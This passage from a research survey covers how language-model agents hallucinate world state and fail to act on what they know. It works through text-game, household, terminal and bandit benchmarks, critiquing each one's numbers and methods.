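| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 19.7 | 1.1 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 47.4 | 1.9 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 17.2 | 29.0 | 0.5 | 11.3 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.9 | 39.0 | 30.9 | 5.1 | 28.7 | 28.1 |

The best models rarely misread the current state of the game, but they do much worse on causal questions. In one level, floodwater advances by a row at each step, and the model has to say which squares a player will still be able to cross later. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 made no errors on this task, while OpenAI's o3 was wrong 43.3% of the time.

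It's debatable whether these errors are hallucinations. A model that reads the level correctly but miscounts the steps until the flood arrives has made a false claim, which counts as a hallucination under Emmy Liu and colleagues' definition. Under a faithfulness standard, it looks more like a mistake in reasoning from accurate information. The memory column is a better measure of how often strong models lose track of the present state of a game. GPT-5.5 and the two Claude models are between 3.8% and 5.9% in that column.

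The way the prompt presents the level also affects the results. GPT-4o-mini hallucinated on 18.8% of probes when the prompt listed the level's objects in words, and on 39.5% when it showed a map drawn in text characters. GPT-5.5's rates were 1.1% and 3.1%. An agent might therefore have more trouble with a text game that prints a map than with one that describes the same rooms in sentences. A third format adds earlier observations, and GPT-5.5's rate with it was 21.3%, but the causal levels appear only in this format, so the high rate may have little to do with the format itself.

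### Thinking for longer

In the gridworlds, extended thinking at the medium setting reduced Sonnet 4.6's perceptual errors from 2.8% to 1.1% but raised its causal errors from 19.7% to 24.0%. At the maximum setting, causal errors rose to 27.1%. Emmy Liu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of thought about the future gives a model more chances to make up plausible intermediate states, but they didn't test this. The rise in causal errors also doesn't seem to happen in every model. GPT-5.5's causal error rate stayed between 24.5% and 25.9% with or without thinking.

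Thinking helped far more in chess. The benchmark uses positions from real puzzles, changed by some random legal moves to make them unfamiliar. Its questions include whether White can capture a certain pawn. GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 48.3% without thinking and 0.3% with it. Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that guessed would get a rate near 50%. Calling such errors hallucinations may be misleading, since the model may have no belief about the position at all.

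The comparison is also unequal, because models without thinking had only 256 tokens for an answer, and thinking models had 16,000 more to reason with. One type of question gives no board and asks how many pieces a side has lost over a sequence of up to 88 moves. Probably no one could answer that reliably without working through the moves.

### Misleading signs

Some levels contain notice boards and signposts that are outdated or false. The model should disregard these when the player's own observations contradict them, but Emmy Liu and colleagues report that models consistently favor written claims over direct observation. In one level, a signpost has three false statements about a room that the model can see, and even strong models partly accept them. In another, a river carries objects away while a board still lists where they started, and models tend to repeat the listed locations instead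 of working out where the objects are now.

The figures for one layout make the picture less clear. The player sets off a chain of three events whose effects are permanent, so a gate that has opened stays open. The level comes with no board, with a board that states the rule correctly, or with a board that falsely says the gate will close again. These are the hallucination rates in percent, with thinking for o3 and GPT-5.5 only:

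| Model | No board | True board | False board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 18.8 | 13.7 | 31.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0 | 35.7 | 45.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.4 | 42.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.3 | 37.5 | 25.0 |

A model that trusted the boards should do best with the true one and worst with the false one. Of these four, only o3 does. Claude Opus 4.6 did worst when the board was accurate, and Emmy Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that written rules can disrupt a model's reasoning whether or not they are true. That can't explain why GPT-5.5 did best with the false board. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that text inside a game can affect how well models do, and that whether it helps or hurts depends on the model.

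Chess is a cleaner test, because the board stays the same and only an added line of notation changes. When that line described the position incorrectly, with two pieces swapped, GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0% and o3's from 2.0% to 6.0%, although both models were also given the correct board.

### Admitting ignorance at a terminal

The last part of HalluWorld uses a Linux terminal instead of a game. A weak agent running on GPT-4o-mini attempted 110 software tasks by typing commands, and other models then answered 529 questions about the record. GPT-5.5 had the lowest overall error rate, at 5.9%, but it was wrong on 23.1% of the uncertainty questions, compared with 0.1% in the gridworlds. Claude Opus 4.6, with thinking, was wrong on 39.4% of the uncertainty questions, compared with 3.4% in the gridworlds.

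Emmy Liu and colleagues conclude that models find it much harder to abstain in realistic settings. This seems plausible, since a terminal record is long and messy, and a missing fact is less obvious than a sealed room. But there are reasons to doubt the size of the effect. A language model, GPT-5.4, wrote the terminal questions and answers from the records and also rated how answerable the questions were. The paper gives two sample uncertainty questions, and the correct answer to both is "contradicted", not "cannot determine". One asks whether some saved model weights include the results of training, when the script never did any training. A model that answered "cannot determine" would be wrong because it was too cautious, not because it was overconfident.

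The program also cut the middle out of any record longer than 60,000 characters. If the deleted part contained the line needed to answer a question correctly, a model could lose the point even though its answer was faithful to the text it received. This could help explain why the error rate on uncertainty questions rose with the length of the record, though longer records may also just be harder.

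### Answers and actions

Most of these quizzes happen outside play, but Emmy Liu and colleagues also asked gridworld questions in the middle of an episode, within a continuing dialogue of moves and observations. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 27.4% with the dialogue, compared with 40.7% when it saw the same states without it. Five of the twelve models did significantly better with the dialogue, and none did significantly worse. However, GPT-5.4-mini had chosen the moves for all twelve models, so the experiment is better evidence about how to present a history than about the effects of acting.

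Even an agent quizzed on its own game may act on different beliefs when it moves. It might say that the pantry is north of the kitchen when the pantry is east, and still get there every time because the kitchen's description lists the exits. A correct answer can also mislead. The question "Which key fits the chest?" directs the model to the relevant lines of the transcript, but nothing in the game may have prompted it to look for them when it was at the chest with the wrong key.

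*Agent-BRACE* (2026) checks what an agent writes unasked, which avoids having to prompt it with questions. A model extracts factual claims from the agent's written belief state, such as "the key is on the table in the library", and labels each with how certain the agent is. A model given a different prompt then checks the claims against the game's true state. A true claim with an unreasonable degree of certainty counts as partially correct. This method can miss false beliefs that the agent never writes down, and it relies on a model's judgment, whereas a fixed quiz can be scored by rules.

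Agents sometimes fail to act on knowledge that they can report. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, put the open model gpt-oss-20b in a gridworld where it had to fetch a key and open a door. The prompt showed the whole grid at every step, so the model had nothing to remember. They describe three failures in which the model walked into a wall although, when asked separately, it correctly answered that this direction was blocked. This resembles the knowing-doing gap, except that the knowledge appears in the answer to a question and not necessarily in the reasoning that led to the move.

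Okcu and colleagues chose the three cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. For 3,194 decisions, the researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activations and inferred from its choices which squares it preferred. Moves the model made after reasoning fitted these estimates better than moves it had to make at once, even though its position was harder to read from the activations after reasoning. The inferred preferences predicted only 45.2% of its moves on new states, so some of the remaining mismatch may come from the estimates rather than the agent.

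## Frozen decision points, planted contradictions and annotated transcripts

Researchers examine individual steps of a run to connect an agent's false beliefs with its actions, because its answers to questions about a room don't show what it will type there. They can stop an agent just before a step where it is likely to go wrong, give it a task that contradicts the room it is in, or search finished transcripts for the step where the problem began. Most of this work uses office software, websites and simulated homes, but the newest work includes text games.

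### Runs frozen before a risky step

Zhang and colleagues built MIRAGE-Bench from runs of real agents in six existing test environments, including a simulated software company. They looked for steps where something in the context tends to trigger a hallucination, and discarded failures with other causes, such as getting lost on a website. At each step they kept, they saved a snapshot of everything the agent could read: the instructions, the history and the latest observation. A model under test receives the snapshot and writes the next action, so every model faces the same decision. The snapshot always contains enough evidence to choose a correct action.

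The snapshots cover six risk settings:

- out-of-scope queries, where a colleague asks the agent something it has no information about;
- unexpected transitions, where the agent's last action had no effect;
- unachievable goals, such as sorting a list by a column called "Company eye" that doesn't exist;
- ill-specified instructions, such as a bug report with a plausible but wrong diagnosis;
- flawed histories, in which the agent has already repeated a useless action or made an error that the environment reported;
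- pop-ups, such as an advertisement for something related to the task.

The password incident mentioned earlier is an example of an unexpected transition. An agent had to tell two colleagues, Mike Chen and Mark Johnson, that their passwords were invalid. After messaging Mike, it tried to open Mark's chat, but it added his name to a click command that should have contained only a button number, so the click did nothing. The next observation still showed the chat with Mike, but the agent typed its message to Mark there, and Mike received Mark's password.

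The faulty click was an ordinary mistake by an agent that didn't know the interface. The agent hallucinated one step later. Its message to the wrong chat shows that it believed the click had worked. Zhang and colleagues warn that the error can spread. If Mike replies with a new password, the agent may take it for Mark's and set the same password for both.

To create more cases like this, Zhang and colleagues took other runs in which an agent switched chats and replaced the observation after the switch with the one before it. OpenAI's o4-mini then read each model's reasoning and action, along with a description of the risk, and scored the response 0 for a hallucinated action, 1 for an incomplete one and 2 for a faithful one. After a failed chat switch, a model that carries on as though the chat had changed scores 0, one that retries without comment scores 1, and one that notes the failure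 and retries scores 2.

The hallucination rate over a set C of snapshots is

HR = (1 / |C|) · Σ over c in C of 1[score(c) = 0]

where the bracket equals 1 if the score is 0 and equals 0 otherwise. The table gives the rates for three of the models.

| Risk setting | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Out-of-scope queries | 0.371 | 0.323 | 0.496 |
| Unexpected transitions | 0.205 | 0.385 | 0.551 |
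| Unachievable goals | 0.457 | 0.593 | 0.557 |
| Ill-specified instructions | 0.203 | 0.348 | 0.493 |
| Flawed history, repeated actions | 0.325 | 0.345 | 0.351 |
| Flawed history, reported errors | 0.185 | 0.311 | 0.377 |
| Pop-ups | 0.150 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| All snapshots | 0.290 | 0.339 | 0.416 |

DeepSeek-reasoner had a lower overall rate of 0.257, but its result is incomplete because some snapshots were too long for it. All these models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Nobody seems to have published results for 2026 models, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

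The hallucination rate (HR) treats an incomplete action like a faithful one, which makes a hesitant model look better. Zhang and colleagues also report an average score u, on a scale from 0 to 1. If incomplete actions count half, the share of faithful actions is 2u − (1 − HR). This gives 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (u = 0.585) and 48% for GPT-4o (u = 0.569). Claude hallucinated less often than GPT-4o but was faithful no more often, because more of its actions were incomplete. Some of the incomplete actions might have turned out well. For example, an agent that goes looking for the answer to a colleague's question is marked incomplete, because the snapshot ends before anyone can see what it finds.

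A score of 0 doesn't always mean the model has a false belief, either. In one snapshot, an agent has clicked the same nonexistent link three times, while its reasoning alternates between needing page 1 and needing page 2. A model that clicks the link again without noticing the repetition scores 0. The cause could be a false belief or frequency bias, as with a second look in the empty top drawer. The rates for repeated actions probably include both.

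### The judge's mistakes

Zhang and colleagues compared o4-mini's scores with human labels on 160 responses, divided about evenly among the three scores. The two agreed on 75.6%. o4-mini gave a 0 to 78.9% of the responses that people had scored 0. They also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, and it gave a 0 to 89.5% of those responses. When they ran o4-mini again with some randomness in its output, it repeated its earlier scores only 82% to 85% of the time.

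These errors limit which comparisons the benchmark can support. Let r be a model's true hallucination rate, s the share of real hallucinations that the judge catches, and f the share of other responses that it wrongly scores 0. Then

measured rate = s·r + f·(1 − r)

Suppose two models both have a true rate of 0.30, and s is 0.789 for both. If f is 0.10 for one and 0.17 for the other, their measured rates are 0.307 and 0.356. A difference in f alone can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The value of f could easily differ between models, because the judge reads their reasoning and they write it differently. The gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-7B is harder to explain this way, since f would have to differ by about 0.18.

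The wording of the judge's prompt also affects its labels. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the number of labels on which GPT-5.4 disagreed with a benchmark changed sharply from one prompt to another. To reduce labelling errors, *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) had a model label each agent decision three times, kept only those where all three labels matched, and had a second model review them. Requiring the labels to match removes errors that vary from run to run, but not mistakes that the labelling model makes every time. It also removes many of the hard cases.

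### Tasks that don't fit the room

Researchers who have a complete list of what is in a room can check an agent's output for nonexistent objects without judging the agent's intentions. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave models a household task and the list of objects in a simulated home. The model had to write the task's goals in a formal notation, for example that the soap ends up inside the washing machine. Any object in the goals that isn't in the home is a hallucination.

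Chakraborty and colleagues created 2,574 new prompts by introducing four kinds of mismatch into ordinary ones. They mentioned an extra object in the task, removed a needed object from the room, renamed the room's objects with synonyms, or replaced them with the objects of an unrelated room. When a needed object is missing or the objects come from an unrelated room, the right response is to produce no plan.

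The table gives the percentage of objects mentioned by each model that didn't exist, in a simulator called VirtualHome.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Extra object in task | Needed object missing | Renamed objects | Unrelated room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
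| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |

Unrelated rooms caused the most hallucinations in nearly every model. Large models mostly ignored the extra objects, but small ones often included them. Rates were generally lower in a second simulator with simpler tasks, though GPT-4o still reached 31.9% in unrelated rooms. Thinking before answering didn't reliably help. With thinking turned off, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate in unrelated rooms fell from 36.0% to 18.4%, but its rate with renamed objects rose from 5.7% to 12.7%.

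Some of these errors are less serious than others. A model that writes "bucket" when the list has "pail" has identified the right object, though a game might reject the command. In another task, the robot must put books on a shelf without bumping into the printer, but there is no printer. A model that adds the goal of not touching the printer has made an error, but the goal does no harm.

The opposite problem is more worrying. A model asked to turn on a missing washing machine turned on the shower instead. Another, asked to pick up and stroke a cat, noted that there was no cat and decided to pick up a pair of trousers. Neither output mentions anything that isn't in the room, so both count as free of hallucination. An agent that can't refuse an impossible task may act on the wrong real object instead, and a count of nonexistent objects would miss that error.

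Chakraborty and colleagues also tested whether feedback could correct the errors in three small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The models revised their answers after receiving either general advice or the names of the objects they had hallucinated. Before feedback, 61–81% of the extra objects planted in the tasks appeared in the models' goals. General advice reduced this to 46–65%, and naming the objects reduced it to 0–5%. In unrelated rooms, the models mentioned 66–71% of the absent objects before feedback, 55–61% after general advice and 25–42% after the objects were named.

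Naming the objects worked well when the model only had to delete a detail, and less well when it had to give up the task. The better method also requires something outside the model to detect the hallucination first. That is easy when the prompt lists everything in the room, but harder in a text game, where an object missing from the agent's list may be behind a door the agent hasn't opened.

### Why these rates are not base rates

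GPT-4o's hallucination rate rises from 1.0% on ordinary prompts to 36.8% in unrelated rooms. Neither figure measures how often GPT-4o would hallucinate in someone's home, because that depends on how often people give it impossible tasks. Zhang and colleagues' overall rates also depend on the mix of tasks. GPT-4o hallucinated on 59.3% of the unachievable goals and on none of the pop-ups, so its rate would be 30% on a benchmark with equal numbers of the two and 44% on one with three times as many unachievable goals. Emmy Liu and colleagues also chose difficult material for HalluWorld's terminal questions. They used a weak agent because they expected it to leave longer and messier records.

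Hallucination seems less common in ordinary tasks, where no contradictions are planted. *Claw-Eval* (2026) sorted agents' failures on general office and software work, and 2.5% of them were false claims to have completed an action. Such claims made up an even smaller share of all runs, but they are only one kind of hallucination, so the total is probably higher.

A low hallucination rate per step can still matter in a long game. Let q be the share of steps at which an agent meets a risky situation, and h its hallucination rate in those situations. Snapshots measure h, but measuring q requires observing ordinary play. If q is 1 in 200 and h is 0.34, the agent hallucinates in a risky situation on 0.17% of steps. Assuming that steps are independent, the chance of at least one such hallucination in a 500-step game is 1 − (1 − 0.0017)⁵⁰⁰, or about 57%.

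### Finding the first wrong step

Snapshots require researchers to know in advance where agents go wrong. *AgentHallu* (Xuannan Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from 693 complete transcripts, averaging 7.6 steps, from seven kinds of agent that answered questions or used software tools. Most of the agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The benchmark counts a plausible but wrong final answer as a hallucination, and 443 of the transcripts ended in one. This definition is broad, closer to that of Lin and colleagues, because it includes arithmetic mistakes and tools that the agent forgot to use.

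The benchmark tests whether models can find the step responsible for a wrong final answer, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right one. If an agent looks up the wrong city in step 2 and calculates a distance from it in step 5, step 2 is responsible. Human annotators applied this rule by tracing each error back through the transcript, with suggestions from language models. Before discussing their disagreements, they agreed on the step 77.9% of the time.

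Models did much worse. The table shows how often they named the right step, as a percentage, by type of error.

| | Planning | Retrieval | Reasoning | User's messages | Tool use | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.4 | 45.1 | 64.4 | 50.7 | 14.6 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5 | 31.3 | 26.8 | 57.6 | 39.7 | 4.9 | 32.7 |
| Average, five proprietary models | 26.9 | 34.6 | 54.9 | 47.9 | 11.6 | 35.7 |
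| Average, eight open models | 5.8 | 11.0 | 13.9 | 17.0 | 6.3 | 10.9 |
| Random guessing | 9.6 | 8.8 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 8.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was best overall when models read the whole transcript at once. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7% when it instead read one step at a time and stopped at the first hallucination, but this used more than three times as many tokens. When GPT-5 read the whole transcript at once, its accuracy fell from 40.3% on transcripts of up to five steps to 23.9% on those with eleven or more. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since a longer transcript has more steps to choose from. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

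Tool use is the most relevant category for games, because the judge has to track what each command did to the environment. The proprietary models did barely better than chance in this category. Ambiguous labels are unlikely to be the reason, because annotators agreed most often on tool use (85.4%). AgentHallu contains no games, but these results are a reason for caution in asking a model to find the first false belief in a long *Zork* transcript. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) uses a model judge to mark the presence, type and location of hallucinations in records of industrial agents, and of these three labels, location most needs checking.

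Models would probably score higher on typical transcripts than they did in AgentHallu. Xuannan Liu and colleagues had four models label every transcript, removed those on which all four agreed, and tested the same four models and nine others on the rest. If they had begun with 1,000 transcripts containing hallucinations and removed 400 that every model got right, a model that found the hallucinated step in 41% of the remaining 600 would have found it in about 65% of the original 1,000.

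### Wrong commands from agents with the facts right

Games avoid many of these difficulties because a program can work out both what the agent should know and what it should do. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Yubo Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) makes use of this and includes frozen states from ALFWorld, TextWorld and a text version of the gridworld BabyAI. For each state, a model chose the next action from a list of all valid actions. In separate requests, it answered questions about the same state, such as what it was carrying and whether its last action had succeeded.

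They tested seventeen fast systems, which choose an option without writing any reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasons first. Across 19,663 states, which also include customer service and other tasks, three of the systems had these results in percent:

| | JEV | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts right, action right | 66.0 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| Facts right, action wrong | 17.3 | 15.3 | 9.9 |
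| A fact wrong, action right | 10.4 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| A fact wrong, action wrong | 6.4 | 3.6 | 1.7 |

(JEV is a commercial system built for fast choices.) GPT-6.1 had every fact right in about 85% of the cases where it chose a wrong action, so false beliefs seem to explain few of its wrong actions. When it got a fact wrong, it still chose a correct action 70% of the time.

But the 85% is probably too high. Yubo Li and colleagues searched ahead in the games to check the errors GPT-6.1 made despite getting the facts right. They found that 34% of these supposedly wrong actions in ALFWorld, 64% in BabyAI and 96% in TextWorld were as good as the official answer. The probes may also have left out a fact that mattered. And since every option on the list was valid, no model could reveal a false belief by trying to take an object that wasn't there.

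To deal with missing facts, Yubo Li and colleagues wrote 1,200 states in which four rules, applied in order, determine the action, and the probes cover every fact the rules need. JEV chose correctly in 79.1% of states when given the transcript and in 100% when given only a list of the facts. It made nearly all its errors despite answering the probes correctly. When the researchers added its probe answers to the prompt, its accuracy rose to 96.8%, so it had the information but didn't combine it when choosing. GPT-6.1 scored 92.8% from the transcript and got all four facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors. For this model, which reasons before choosing, misreading the transcript was therefore the main cause of error once the test supplied clear rules.

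In some games, errors that come with a false belief also tend to do more harm. Among the fourteen fast systems that got more than half of their actions right, 20% of TextWorld errors that came with a wrong fact made the game impossible to finish, compared with 6% of errors that came with the facts right. In ALFWorld, almost no error of either kind made the game impossible to finish.

The ALFWorld results show most clearly that an agent can have accurate beliefs and still fail to work out what to do next. JEV correctly answered 99.7% of questions about which places it had visited and 96.9% of those about where it had seen the objects it needed. Adding the relevant facts to its prompt improved its choices by only 5.3 percentage points, while telling it the next sub-goal, such as finding an object or taking it to the sink, improved them by 16.3 points. When JEV had to name the sub-goal itself,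 it was right 66.8% of the time.

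## Experiments on greedy and repetitive choice

Even in ALFWorld, where the fast system JEV had nearly every fact right, choosing well takes planning, so a wrong command may come from a poor plan rather than a bias. Text bandits remove the need for planning. A bandit is a set of options, each of which gives a random reward around a fixed average that the player doesn't know. In the text version, the prompt describes a room with several colored buttons and lists every press so far with its reward, and the model chooses which button to press next. The goal is to collect the highest total reward in a fixed number of presses.

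The list is accurate and complete, and pressing a button doesn't change the rewards that any button gives. The true average rewards are hidden, but they would be hidden from an ideal player too. A poor choice therefore isn't a hallucination unless the model misreads the list. The task is to decide how often to press the button that has given the best rewards so far and how often to test the others.

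### Three ways to choose among five buttons

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five buttons. The player has pressed green for a reward of 0.3, blue for 0.1, orange for −0.5, red for 0.5, and green again for 0.24, but has not yet tried yellow.

A greedy player presses red, which has the highest average so far. A player with a frequency bias presses green, which appears most often in the list. The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB), a standard algorithm for bandits, instead gives each button a value:

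UCB(a) = average reward of a + √(2 ln t ÷ n(a))

Here t is the number of presses so far, and n(a) is the number of times the player has pressed button a. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the player learns more about the button.

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | UCB value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 1 | 0.50 | 1.79 | 2.29 |
| Blue | 1 | 0.10 | 1.79 | 1.89 |
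| Green | 2 | 0.27 | 1.27 | 1.54 |
| Orange | 1 | −0.50 | 1.79 | 1.29 |
| Yellow | 0 | unknown | infinite | infinite |

The rule picks yellow because an untried button always has an infinite value. Blue ranks above green despite its lower average, since one press is weaker evidence than two.

In ordinary play, greediness and frequency bias soon become hard to tell apart. If the greedy player presses red twice more and keeps getting high rewards, red is both the best button so far and the most frequent one in the list.

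### Early tests on GPT-4

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether language models explore at all. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 chose among buttons that gave a reward of either 1 or 0. In the harder version, one of the five buttons gave a 1 60% of the time and the other four did so 40% of the time. In more than 60% of runs with the simplest prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button early on and never went back to it.

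A greedy rule fails in a similar way. Suppose the rule presses each button once and then always presses the one with the highest average reward. The best button gives a reward of 0 on its first press with probability 0.4, and at least one of the other four gives a reward of 1 on its first press with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 0.87. When both happen, the rule never presses the best button again, because that button's average stays at 0 while the other's stays above 0. This alone makes the rule fail in 0.4 × 0.87, or about 35%, of runs.

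Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried dozens of combinations of prompt and settings, and only one produced satisfactory exploration. It used GPT-4 with a prompt that included a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and each button's press count and average reward in place of the list of presses. The same prompt with the raw list failed. Some other combinations failed in the opposite way, because the model pressed all the buttons about equally often and never settled on the better ones.

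### Greediness and frequency bias in Gemma 2

Schmied and colleagues looked for the causes of such failures in three sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 27B). They measured greediness by action coverage, the share of the K buttons that the model has tried by step t:

C_t = (number of buttons pressed at least once by step t) ÷ K

With ten buttons and 50 presses, the 2B model tried 40% of the buttons on average, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65%. The models tried few new buttons after the first ten presses. When they had to answer without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. With 20 buttons, even the largest models left more than half untried.

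These figures, including the 65%, depend on how the options are labeled. When Schmied and colleagues used numbers instead of colors, the 27B model's coverage rose to almost 90% with ten options and 60% with 20. Perhaps numbering gives the model an order in which to try them.

Low coverage also doesn't always lead to worse results. Results are usually measured by cumulative regret, which is the sum, over all presses, of the difference between the best button's true average and that of the button pressed. With 20 buttons, the 9B and 27B models had less regret after 50 presses than UCB did. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short run, which seems right because UCB spends its first 20 presses trying every button once and has only 30 left to use what it has learned.

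To separate frequency bias from greediness, Schmied and colleagues wrote the history of button presses themselves. They generated between two and ten random presses, then repeated the last one up to 100 times. They counted choosing the most frequent button as a frequent choice only if another button in the history had a higher average reward. The 2B model made frequent choices 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27B model, which mostly chose the button with the highest average reward. Schmied and colleagues suspect that frequency bias comes from training models to imitate text, and reinforcement-learning fine-tuning reduced it in the 2B model.

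### How Schmied and colleagues measured the knowing-doing gap

For this test, the prompt told the 27B model to write out the UCB rule, compute each button's value, and act on the results. The model did this for 50 presses in each of 64 bandits. Schmied and colleagues recomputed the values and counted the reasoning as correct if the model's figures gave the highest value to the right button, even if the figures themselves were slightly off. They then sorted the presses into three groups:

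- optimal, if the button had the highest UCB value of all;
- greedy, if it had only the highest value among the buttons tried so far;
- other, for everything else.

According to the paper's introduction, the model's reasoning was correct 87% of the time, and the model pressed the greedy button in 64% of those cases. The results section lists 58% greedy and 21% optimal presses, which may be shares of all presses rather than of those with correct reasoning.

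The definitions tie this gap closely to greediness. Once the model has tried every button, the tried button with the highest value also has the highest value overall, so pressing it counts as optimal rather than greedy. A press can therefore count as greedy only while some button is untried. During that period, the model's reasoning can count as correct if it writes that untried buttons have infinite value, even if it computes no other value correctly. So the test mainly shows that the model could state that untried buttons come first and then press a familiar one. Consistent with this, the 27B model almost matched UCB when it had to try each button once before choosing freely.

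A sample response raises a further doubt. The model had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It wrote that the other buttons had infinite values and that it would explore them later, then claimed that green had the highest value and pressed green. The model drew the wrong conclusion from its own figures and acted on it, which could just as well be called a reasoning error. It didn't name the right button and then press another. The published percentages don't distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

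Smaller models may reason correctly too rarely for the gap between reasoning and choice to matter. *PaperGuide* (2026) used a similar test with three buttons and found that Qwen2.5-7B reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of steps and chose correctly in 41.6% of those.

*STOCKTAKE* (2026) makes a different criticism, that a count of mismatches doesn't show how much they hurt performance. It proposes comparing an agent with an ideal player that has the same information, like the one that keeps a belief state in a text game. An agent that does worse than a player who can see the hidden state may only have lacked information.

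### People and models with the same payoffs

People also make systematic errors when they learn from rewards, so a model's bias might be copied from humans. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) tested this in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*. They had 110 people and two small commercial models choose between two options, A and B, for 100 rounds. After each round, the players saw the reward from both options, so they did not need to explore.

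The table shows how often they chose B, in percent. The figures for the models are from runs in which every prompt contained the full history of payoffs.

| Option A | Option B | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0 | 1 (90% of rounds) or −10 (10%) | 90 | 74 | 71 |
| Always 0 | −1 (90%) or 10 (10%) | 33 | 16 | 28 |
| 6 or 0, equally likely | 8 when A pays 6, otherwise 0 | 77 | 96 | 91 |
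| 6 or 0, equally likely | 9 when A pays 0, otherwise 0 | 53 | 61 | 65 |

Most players chose B in the first task, where it loses an average of 0.1 per round, and most avoided it in the second, where it gains an average of 0.1. People and models both behaved as though the rare, large payoff mattered less than it did, which psychologists call underweighting rare events.

The causes seem to differ. In the first task, 98% of GPT-4o mini's choices matched the rule of taking whatever paid best in the last round, compared with 67% of people's choices. Since B beats A in 90% of rounds, anyone who follows this rule will choose B about 90% of the time, even without any view about rare events. After a loss of 10, the models avoided B for only one round. People reacted least to the loss three rounds later and then became more cautious again, which Horowitz and Plonsky take as a sign that people were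 searching for a pattern.

The first task isn't strong evidence of bias by itself. The loss is rare enough that B's average is still above zero after 100 rounds in about 45% of runs, so a player who judged only by the averages would often prefer B. The fourth task is more convincing because B is ahead after 100 rounds in about 97% of runs. When the history appeared as an ordinary conversation instead of a summary in each prompt, both models followed the last-round rule in 100% of rounds, to the nearest percent, and chose B only about half the time, even though the evidence for B was in their context.

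This recency bias differs from greediness. A greedy player relies on the average results of the options it has tried and neglects the others, whereas these models made little use of most results they had seen. Both models are from 2024 and had to answer with a single letter, without room to reason.

### What changes in reasoning models

Letting a model reason helps, at least when the rewards stay the same. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Ziyuan Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to the choices of people and models:

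P(choose k) ∝ exp(β · [Q_k + φ·S_k + ρ·(1 if k was the last choice, otherwise 0)])

Q_k is the estimated average reward of option k, and S_k is the uncertainty about it. A low β means choices are more random. A high φ means the player seeks out uncertain options (directed exploration), and a high ρ means it tends to repeat its last choice.

With two options and fixed averages, more thinking raised φ. OpenAI's o3-mini exceeded the human level, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to it. A harder game had four options whose averages drifted over 300 rounds, so an option that was poor early on could become the best. Thinking helped here too, but the models still showed almost no directed exploration. People had the lowest total regret, although Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came close to the human level with thinking.

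Ziyuan Zhang and colleagues found that people tended to repeat their last choice in the four-option game, while the models showed no consistent tendency to do so. The results on greediness are less clear. A second formula, which measures how fast a player stops exploring, indicated that o3-mini explored too little, even though its φ was higher than people's. Most of the models without thinking explored too much by this measure, and their random presses didn't become rarer over time.

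Newer models also settle too early in tasks designed with traps. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models a limited number of queries to find the best solution to a hidden problem. In one task, the model must find a narrow, high peak among several low hills. In another, it searches a tree in which some branches score well at first and then barely improve, while others start low and end high. In the third, it looks for true-or-false settings that satisfy as many hidden conditions as possible. The table shows the best solution found within 48 queries, as a share of the maximum.

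| | Hidden peak | Tree | Hidden conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Simple search program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

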